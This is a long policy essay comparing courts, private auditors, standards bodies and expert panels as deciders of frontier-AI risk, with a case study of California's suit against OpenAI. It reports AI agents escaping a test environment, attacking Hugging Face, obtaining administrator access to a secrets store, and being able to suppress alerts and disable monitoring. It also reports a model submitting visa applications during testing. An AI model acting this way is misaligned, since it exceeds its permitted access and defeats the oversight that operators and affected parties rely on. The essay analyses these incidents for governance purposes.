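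When someone asks a California court to stop a model before trial, the judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The stronger the plaintiff's case, the less harm they need to show, and vice versa. This is close to comparing *p* × *R* with (1 − *p*) × *W*, the expected harms of a wrongful release and a wrongful refusal, although judges seldom use numbers.

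### Which experts a court will hear

Before jurors hear an expert, the judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable enough. The leading federal case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert testimony has also stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

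UK AISI's Zero Energy test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, would do well on some of these points because other evaluators could repeat it and the institute published its conditions. But nobody knows its error rate as a measure of real danger. The Supreme Court added in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. A developer's lawyers would make that objection to any inference from a simulated network without a security team to a real one with a good team. The Court also told appeal courts to defer to the trial judge on admission, so one judge could admit the test, another could exclude it, and an appeal court might uphold both decisions.

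Bonta filed in a California court, which applies the state's own rules on expert evidence. Judges there ask whether specialists generally accept a new scientific technique, and they must exclude speculative testimony. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), an expert calculated that a small maker of dental implants had lost between $200 million and more than $1 billion in future profits, although its highest annual profit had been about $100,000. The state's supreme court agreed that the forecast was too speculative for a jury to hear. An expert who estimated the cost of a future AI catastrophe would face the same objection.

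### What courts do well

Courts have some strengths that American agencies have lost or never had. A president can dismiss the officials in charge of testing but not a federal judge. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon while it was in open conflict with Anthropic. State judges have less protection. Californians elect their trial judges for six-year terms, and they also elect the attorney general.

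A court can also compel a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify under oath. METR, by contrast, could publish only what Anthropic let it publish, and CAISI tests models only if developers agree. Bonta's office can issue subpoenas itself, and it served an investigative one on OpenAI on September 30 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company sent back "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order the company to produce its records and to punish it if it refuses.

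Cross-examination can expose a vague claim. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers. A lawyer could quickly find out by asking OpenAI which customers it meant.

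Judges publish their reasons, which the Commerce Department did not do when it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. But juries give no reasons, and most civil cases settle before anyone rules on the facts.

Judging a past event is also easier than forecasting one. The attack left logs, and nobody has to guess whether the agents could have broken out. But knowing the outcome distorts judgment about what people should have expected. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave two groups the same evidence about a city's flood risk. One group decided, as if at an administrative hearing, whether the city should pay for a precaution, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. The other group learned that a flood had occurred, and most of them decided, as if at a trial, that the city had been negligent. Warning jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

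### Shavell's four factors

Liability, unlike regulation, leaves companies to choose their own precautions. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between the two depends on four factors.

Shavell favored liability when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because the better-informed party then chooses the precautions. AI developers usually know far more about their own models than the government does. But intelligence agencies know more about foreign attackers, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. On balance, developers' greater knowledge still favors liability, but only if they expect to pay for what goes wrong.

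**Can the company pay?** A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harms larger than its assets. Suppose a developer could spend $3 billion to cut the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. That would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, well over what it cost. But a developer with assets of $1 trillion would save only $1 billion in expected damages, so the threat of a lawsuit alone wouldn't persuade it to spend the money. Insurance may not cover the rest. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

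Courts can decide these questions only if someone sues, and Shavell listed the usual reasons why nobody does: the harm is spread thinly over many people, it appears years later, or its source is hard to prove. AI companies do get sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Florida had already sued in June, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). But the state suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, who know which product they used, while the victims of a criminal who had help from a model may never find out that a model was involved. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to sue in.

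Shavell thought that the cost of running each system generally favored liability over regulation, because liability costs little until something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every day. The saving is small for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers to inspect, and a single lawsuit over their models could occupy dozens of engineers and lawyers for years.

For an ordinary AI accident, with an identifiable victim and a solvent developer, the four factors make a decent case for leaving the matter to courts. For catastrophic harm, ability to pay is decisive, because even a perfect court can't deter a company with damages it could never pay. Shavell expected that the best answer would often combine liability and regulation. He also thought that a company that had obeyed every regulation should not automatically escape liability, because companies might otherwise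 skip worthwhile precautions that no regulator had thought of.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the problem of payment. If a model causes a limited accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the worse outcome, even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless. Weil would also apply strict liability to dangerous AI development and require developers to carry insurance.

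A simplified version of the arithmetic goes as follows. Let *q* be the chance of a limited accident, *r* the chance of a catastrophe and *K* the loss from that catastrophe, which nobody could collect. The developer faces the full expected cost if the extra damages, *D*, satisfy

*q* × *D* = *r* × *K*, or *D* = *rK* / *q*.

If a limited accident has a 1% chance, a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion, *D* is $100 billion. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 0.001%, *D* should be $10 billion. A jury would have to choose between these figures with almost no data, and a judge who followed *Sargon* might not let an expert suggest either. The extra damages also improve safety only if the precautions that prevent small accidents prevent large ones too, so Weil would concentrate the damages on accidents for which that is true.

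The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out punitive damages 145 times as large as the plaintiffs' compensation and said that few awards of ten times or more would be lawful. If the limited accident did $500 million of damage, Weil's remedy in this example would be 200 times as large. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) bars juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would be most of the victims in a catastrophe. Weil's side can cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But *TXO* involved deliberate fraud, and the Court has become stricter since.

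Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes instead that the government cover catastrophic losses and charge developers in advance, with fees based on experts' estimates of each developer's risk. Those estimates would also be rough, but the scheme could start working before any accident. Weil's scheme starts working only after an accident, so it would fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe. It would also give developers a reason to conceal near misses, since disclosing one could cost them $100 billion. A law that adopted Weil's scheme would therefore need strict reporting duties and someone to enforce them.

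### How much science do judges understand?

In his partial dissent in *Daubert*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he was at a loss to know what the majority meant by "falsifiability" (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong), and that he suspected some other judges would be too. He was right about the other judges. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening experts, and most could explain peer review and general acceptance. But only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates.

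A judge assessing a capability evaluation would most need to understand error rates, because a flagged model may still be more likely safe than dangerous. But the survey is 25 years old, and it asked judges to explain the ideas without help. In court they would have briefs, experts and time to read. In the 1976 lead case, generalist appeal judges worked out why one highway study didn't contradict another.

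Patent cases give another measure, because trial judges must decide what a patent's technical language covers, and one specialized court, the Federal Circuit, hears the appeals. *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (Kimberly Moore, 2001) found that the Federal Circuit concluded trial judges had misread the patent in 33% of the cases appealed. *Practice Makes Perfect?* (David Schwartz, 2008) found that experience apparently didn't help trial judges. *Informal Deference* (J. Jonas Anderson and Peter Menell, 2014) reported that the rate had fallen to roughly a quarter.

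These numbers are weaker evidence of incompetence than they look. People mostly appeal the close cases, and a reversal shows that two courts disagreed, not that the higher one was right. Many of the disputes were also more about the meaning of words than about engineering. But if a ruling has a one-in-four chance of being reversed on appeal, a company can't rely on it when making plans, and an AI developer would have the same difficulty.

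### Borrowing expertise

Federal judges can appoint their own experts but seldom do. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed them for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), only about one in five had ever appointed one, and most of those had done so only once. The outcome of these cases almost always agreed with the appointed expert's advice. This suggests that neutral experts are influential and that the choice of expert can largely decide the case.

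The lawsuits over silicone breast implants had a good scientific panel, but it was appointed late. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer asked four scientists to examine claims that implants caused diseases of the immune system. In 1998 they reported that the evidence did not support a link. By then the manufacturers had agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion, and the largest of them, Dow Corning, had filed for bankruptcy. A judge in an AI case would do better to appoint a panel at the start, though finding its members would be difficult because most specialists work for the defendant or a competitor, or hope to.

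A judge can also hand part of a case to a special master, often a lawyer or a specialist, who takes evidence and reports back. But in 1998 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the trial judge in an antitrust case against Microsoft had given a special master too much of the judge's own job. The settlement that ended the main case against Microsoft used experts more successfully. From 2002, a committee of three software specialists had access to Microsoft's source code and checked whether the company was obeying the court's order. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third.

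Congress could go further and create a specialized court. Special masters in Washington have decided vaccine injury claims without juries since the late 1980s, and a tax on vaccines funds the compensation. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused autism. The special masters chose test cases, heard the scientists at length and rejected the theory in careful opinions in 2009. Specialist judges can therefore handle bitterly disputed science, but those decisions came about seven years after the joint proceeding began in 2002. A court for frontier AI would also have too few cases for its judges to stay busy or learn much, and the same few companies would appear before it every time. Training some existing judges and keeping a list of neutral experts would be cheaper. Some other countries put technical members on their tribunals, which partly makes up for judges' lack of technical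 knowledge.

### When a fine needs a jury

Congress isn't completely free to choose between agencies and courts. The Securities and Exchange Commission used an in-house judge to fine the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge resembled the fraud claims that juries had always decided.

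The majority distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court had let an agency impose fines under detailed workplace safety rules that had no equivalent in the common law. An AI agency might rely on that case to fine a developer for skipping a required test. To fine the developer for lying to the public about a test, or for carelessly causing harm, it would probably have to persuade a federal jury. Jurors may therefore end up deciding whether a company's description of a hacking benchmark was misleading, while the agency still decides whether to license the model, since refusing a license isn't a fine.

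*Jarkesy* doesn't bind state courts. California's supreme court ruled in 2020 that a defendant has no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law, so a judge will probably decide Bonta's penalty claims.

### California v. OpenAI

Bonta brought the case under two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents in the complaint, including one in which agents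 obtained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that pointing to other labs won't be a full defense, but it may still help. If no lab could contain such agents, the state will have trouble showing what a careful lab would have done, other than not run the test.

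| Question for the court | Useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack? | Earlier escapes, staff messages, capability tests from before July | OpenAI |
| Was the test environment too weak? | Its design, and what other developers used | OpenAI, its rivals, security experts |
| Was the monitoring adequate? | Logs, alerts and staffing records | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
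| Did OpenAI mislead the public? | Its safety claims, internal policies and full list of incidents | OpenAI and the public record |
| What would make future tests safe? | Experts' forecasts | Both sides' experts, or the court's own |

OpenAI holds most of the evidence about past events, so the court's power to compel documents matters more here than anyone's scientific training. The state's lawyers could not have established much about those events from outside the company.

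On foreseeability, the complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. If the logs confirm this, the judge hardly needs an expert. The complaint also criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments. This criticism is weaker, because evaluators such as UK AISI also remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. The relevant question is whether the test environment was secure enough to contain a model without safeguards.

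Monitoring will be harder to judge. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. A judge can fairly easily compare the framework with what OpenAI did. But Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The judge will have to separate what OpenAI learned in October from what it should have known in July, and hindsight misleads people when they make that distinction.

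The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends partly on what counts as "losing control" of an agent, and engineers have no agreed definition. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators and had disclosed only 27. The company may have hidden serious incidents, or it may have given the state a list that included trivial ones. The judge would need the whole list to tell, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents.

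Even the size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $400,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that Headwaters Wire reports is a violation, it is $88 million. California courts have sometimes counted one violation per victim. By that count, the total would be $5 billion if OpenAI's safety claims misled a million people.

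The order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the money, and it would take the judge furthest from ordinary court work. An order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce, but one requiring a particular kind of isolated network might be obsolete within a year. A committee like the one that monitored Microsoft could keep the requirements current, although the judge would then be running a small regulatory agency for one company. The order might also come too late. In California's public nuisance case against makers of lead paint, local governments sued in 2000, won at trial in 2013 and settled in 2019.

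Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits asked the same court for a much broader remedy than he did. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted diverted resources as such a loss in a doctors' association's case in 2023, so the court may let them sue.

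Their complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it without applying the reliability tests that expert testimony must pass. So a judge could consider Amodei's estimate as evidence against Anthropic, though not automatically against Google, but might exclude the same estimate from a hired scientist. The estimate is a guess about the whole future of AI and doesn't establish how dangerous any particular model is.

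The judge would have to forecast what five companies' unreleased models will do, decide how much risk Californians should accept, and weigh that risk against the models' possible benefits. An order would bind only the companies in the lawsuit, so developers in China and new American firms could carry on. The judge would also have no staff to check whether the five companies had stopped.

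## Can private auditors, standards bodies or expert panels decide instead?

A judge who ordered five companies to stop building models would have no staff to check whether they obeyed. People outside government could do that checking, and could also write technical rules or settle disputed facts. Legislators have three main ways to use them.

### Verifiers, standards and panels

In a system of licensed verifiers, the legislature sets a goal or a list of duties, and an agency approves private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to check whether developers meet it. A developer hires a verifier and gives it access to its models and records. The verifier runs tests and reports whether the developer passes. A pass has some legal effect, such as permission to release a model or protection in a lawsuit. The agency re-checks a sample of the verifiers' work and can withdraw its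 approval. Some 2026 American bills rely on private verifiers.

At a standards body, a committee of engineers, mostly from industry, drafts a technical rule, invites comments, votes on it and revises it every few years. A statute or regulation then refers to the standard instead of spelling out the details. Congress did this in 1992 when it defined small electric motors partly by a publication of the manufacturers' trade association.

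A **fact-finding panel** is a group of independent scientists who answer factual questions from an official. They hear the evidence and publish their answers with reasons. They don't recommend a policy, and the official decides what to do with the answers. The EU has a scientific panel for AI, though its job is somewhat different.

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

The law professor Gillian Hadfield has argued for licensed verifiers over several years, partly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield argues that governments can't write detailed rules for frontier models because most of the relevant knowledge is inside private companies and there is no established science of testing models or making them safe. Governments have therefore left companies and industry committees to decide how much risk is acceptable,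 with little public control.

In a regulatory market, the government would take back that decision by setting the required outcome. For biological weapons, the outcome might be that a model doesn't make a private group more likely to build one than it would be without AI. Licensed private regulators would compete to turn this into tests and working rules, and every developer would have to sign up with one. The regulators' fees and investors' money would pay for research into better tests.

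Competition is also supposed to keep the regulators honest. A government could revoke one license among several, but it could hardly close down its only private regulator. Hadfield compares the scheme to FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's rules. The precedent is only partial because FINRA has no competitors and the SEC doesn't judge it by outcomes.

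Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to please their customers, but points out that they would lose every customer if they lost their license. She therefore expects industry to capture private regulators no more often than public ones, and perhaps less often.

Whether private regulators can decide these questions depends on whether the government can tell when one is failing. Officials could judge a regulator of driverless cars by counting accidents, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a good regulator approves models that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one approves models that each have a 1% chance. After ten models, the good regulator has a 99% chance of having had no catastrophes, and the careless one still has a 90% chance.

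Officials would have to test the regulators in some other way, perhaps by giving them a model with a known fault. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a similar exercise, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only send the model questions, without seeing its weights or training data. A licensing law would therefore need to guarantee access as well as competence. Otherwise a developer can control what a verifier sees, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's report.

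### Who hires the auditor?

Credit rating agencies have long worked under a similar arrangement. American regulators let banks and funds treat a bond as safe if an approved agency rated it highly. The bond's issuer chose and paid the agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crash, reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

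Honest raters might also have missed the housing crash, so that figure doesn't prove the payments were to blame. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, provides cleaner evidence. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In between, Moody's tended to give the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

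More competition didn't help either. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two older ones, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Hadfield could fairly reply that the rating agencies had little reason to fear losing their licenses. The 2006 law that Congress passed to supervise them barred the SEC from regulating the substance of their ratings.

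Frontier AI is unusually ill-suited to a market in private regulators. Hadfield expects there to be fewer private regulators than companies, which makes the regulators easier to oversee. But if six developers shared three regulators, each regulator would have two customers on average, and one that rejected a developer's model might lose that customer and half its income.

Even if every verifier is honest, developers could also shop around for one that passes their model. The test in the earlier example of 1,000 models caught 80% of the dangerous ones. Suppose a developer can quietly try three verifiers that use such a test, their mistakes are independent, and the developer needs only one pass. A dangerous model then has a 49% chance of getting through (1 − 0.8³), up from 20%, and the chance that an approved model is dangerous doubles from 2.5% to about 5%. A law could prevent this by making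 developers register each test before it starts and disclose every result.

The Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees approve parts of new aircraft on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the employees who answered an internal survey in 2016 had felt undue pressure in that role. These employees worked for the manufacturer, so the case is weak evidence about outside auditors. But it does suggest that an agency shouldn't hand over so much checking that it can no longer tell when the checking is poor.

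Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), these auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59% actually did. To test a remedy, the researchers assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less.

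An AI agency could copy most of this by choosing the verifier, collecting the fees from developers and repeating some tests. Repeating a test is harder for AI, because engineers agree on how to measure smoke from a chimney but not on how to measure a model's ability to hack a hospital. Assigning verifiers at random would also weaken the competition through which Hadfield wants to fund research, though the government could fund it separately.

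### The White House accord

In the United States, developers are about to hire auditors with no licensing scheme in place. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord says Congress might one day make these steps law.

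Each company picks its own auditor to "partner with" under the accord, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. The auditor must assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Since the company designs the controls, an auditor could approve a weak filter that works as designed. The accord doesn't make the auditor responsible for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

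The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of the vice chairs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has already gone beyond the accord's text by telling developers to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman.

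The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

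The auditors will start up to a month before the companies have to finish the standards to be audited, and the board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. METR needed eleven weeks to answer one question at Anthropic, so a thorough audit by the end of January seems unlikely.

The companies promised to announce their plans for controls, so the public will see those. But the auditors report to each company's board committee, and the published commitments don't require anyone to release the audit findings. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell a critical audit from a friendly one.

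A company that misses a date faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to hold the board meetings in time, in the White House's words as reported by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The administration could still press a company informally, and developers have reason to take such pressure seriously after the restriction of Fable 5 in June. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might also break laws against deceptive business practices.

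*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. The accord commits companies to a board committee that must be told bad news, which could matter inside a large firm. But the developer chooses the auditor, presumably pays it, and controls what the public learns. The ratings and pollution studies both found that private checkers in that position were too lenient.

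### When the law cites a standard

Standards bodies have a better record with machines that change slowly. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. A decade later, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code. Many states wrote it into law, so legislators didn't have to work out how thick a steel plate should be.

The committees are open to capture, though. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a fire safety association's electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipe failed 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law, because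 a private association isn't a legislature, even if governments routinely adopt its rules.

AI companies could dominate a committee even more easily, because they employ so many of the specialists. Updating the law can also be slow, because a federal regulation that refers to a standard must name a particular edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency adopts it. This stops a private committee from changing the law by itself, but the legal version can become outdated, as California's 10^26 threshold may.

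A standard would suit the parts of AI testing that change least, such as how to isolate a test network, what to record in each run and how to identify a model's version. It would be a poor way to set the pass mark, because the acceptable number of successful break-ins depends on how much risk the public should accept, and the engineers on a standards committee have no special right to decide that.

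### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to keep scientists away from that kind of choice. In *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967), he wrote about "mixed decisions", which have both a scientific part and a moral or political part. Scientists who advise on them often favor one policy, and officials can't easily separate the evidence from that preference. Kantrowitz proposed that a group of scientists argue each side before other scientists acting as judges, who would publish only their conclusions about the facts.

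A task force he led for a White House advisory group worked out the procedure in *The Science Court Experiment* (1976). Each side would list the facts it considered important. The other side would accept or challenge each one, and a mediator would try to narrow the differences. The two sides would then cross-examine each other on the remaining disagreements in front of judges from neighboring fields who had no stake in the dispute.

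If a panel of judges had heard the dispute over Fable 5, the model that the Commerce Department restricted in June, Anthropic and the government would probably have agreed that Amazon's technique got the model to find several flaws. They would probably have disagreed about whether the technique could enable harder attacks, and the judges could have asked for an experiment. The commerce secretary would still have decided whether hundreds of millions of people should lose access to the model for 18 days. Even if the judges had reached no verdict, the public would have learned what the two sides disagreed about.

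No federal agency ever ran a science court. Critics worried about who would choose the questions and the judges, and thought that a "court" would give a provisional scientific opinion too much authority. Minnesota came closest in the late 1970s, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one to examine the health effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were fighting. Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone described the attempt in *The Science Court on Trial in Minnesota* (1978). The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the line was needed and why they should bear the burden of it, which a ruling on health alone would not have addressed, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

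### Can anyone separate the facts from the values?

The deeper objection to this proposal comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgment whenever they decide how much evidence is enough. A panel makes such a judgment when it declares a model "dangerous." Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists can instead report a probability and let somebody else act on it. The two regulators in the earlier example, who disagreed about what to do at 37%, could both have used the same panel's report, which would have favored neither.

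Jeffrey's answer resolves much of the problem, but values can also enter before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas gives an example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from the same rats, which had eaten the toxic chemical dioxin, and disagreed about how many had tumors. Someone more afraid of missing a cancer has reason to count the borderline cases. AI evaluators face similar choices. If a model gets into a network in 9 of 12 runs, but in two of those it used a shortcut that a real network might not have, evaluators could score it 9 or 7.

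Some factual questions also can't be answered by any practical experiment. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called them "trans-scientific" in 1972. He estimated that directly testing whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate by half a percent would take about eight billion mice. How likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe in the next five years is probably such a question, and a panel's answer would be mostly judgment.

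A panel is still useful for narrower questions, as the four scientists who examined breast implants for Judge Sam Pointer showed. It should publish how it counted borderline cases and what the result would have been if it had counted them differently. It should also give a range of probabilities and any dissents, so that an official can see whether the disagreement affects the decision.

### How much public power can a private body hold?

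A panel that only advises raises few constitutional problems, but more arise when a private body's decisions bind companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for everyone else. The Court objected especially to giving some companies power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a new coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court used similar reasoning in 2025, when it let a private company calculate telephone fees because the Federal Communications Commission had the final say.

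Lower courts have disagreed about how closely the government must supervise a private regulator. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the power to write and enforce national rules for horse racing. The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the commission that power, and two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit still objected to the private enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider.

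The same doctrine has been applied to FINRA, which Hadfield takes as a model. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business at once. A verifier that could block a frontier model on its own authority would be in a similar position, since a few months' delay can make a model obsolete. State constitutions also limit delegation to private bodies. In 1997, Texas's supreme court struck down a grant of power to a cotton growers' foundation.

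The accord's auditors avoid these problems because their findings bind nobody. If Congress required developers to get a verifier's certificate before releasing a model, it would be safest to have the agency approve the verifier's testing methods, bar developers from owning a verifier that judges their rivals, and let developers who are refused a certificate appeal to the agency before the refusal becomes final. The agency would need enough experts of its own to decide those appeals.

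## How does the European Union divide the decisions?

The European Union has given most decisions about frontier models to the European Commission, its executive body. The two lawmaking chambers, the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, set the initial threshold for frontier models in the AI Act of 2024 and can veto changes to that threshold. Developers, outside scientists and judges have smaller roles.

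| Decision | Who makes it first | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the compute threshold lie? | Parliament and Council, and later the Commission | Parliament or Council, by objecting |
| Does a particular model pose systemic risk? | The Commission, after hearing the developer | EU courts, if the Commission made a clear error |
| How much risk is too much? | The developer, in its own safety framework | The Commission |
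| How large should a fine be? | The Commission | EU courts, which can set a new amount |

### One model's path through the Act

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold in California's law but well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU's AI Act presumes that such a model can match the most advanced ones and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Developers plan their computation in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends.

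The developer can argue in its notification that this model is an exception, for example because it is much less capable than the leading models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must reject the argument if the developer doesn't prove it. The Commission therefore doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. Legislators have decided that the developer loses when the evidence is unclear, though they have not written a probability into the law.

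The developer can launch the model without prior approval, but it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

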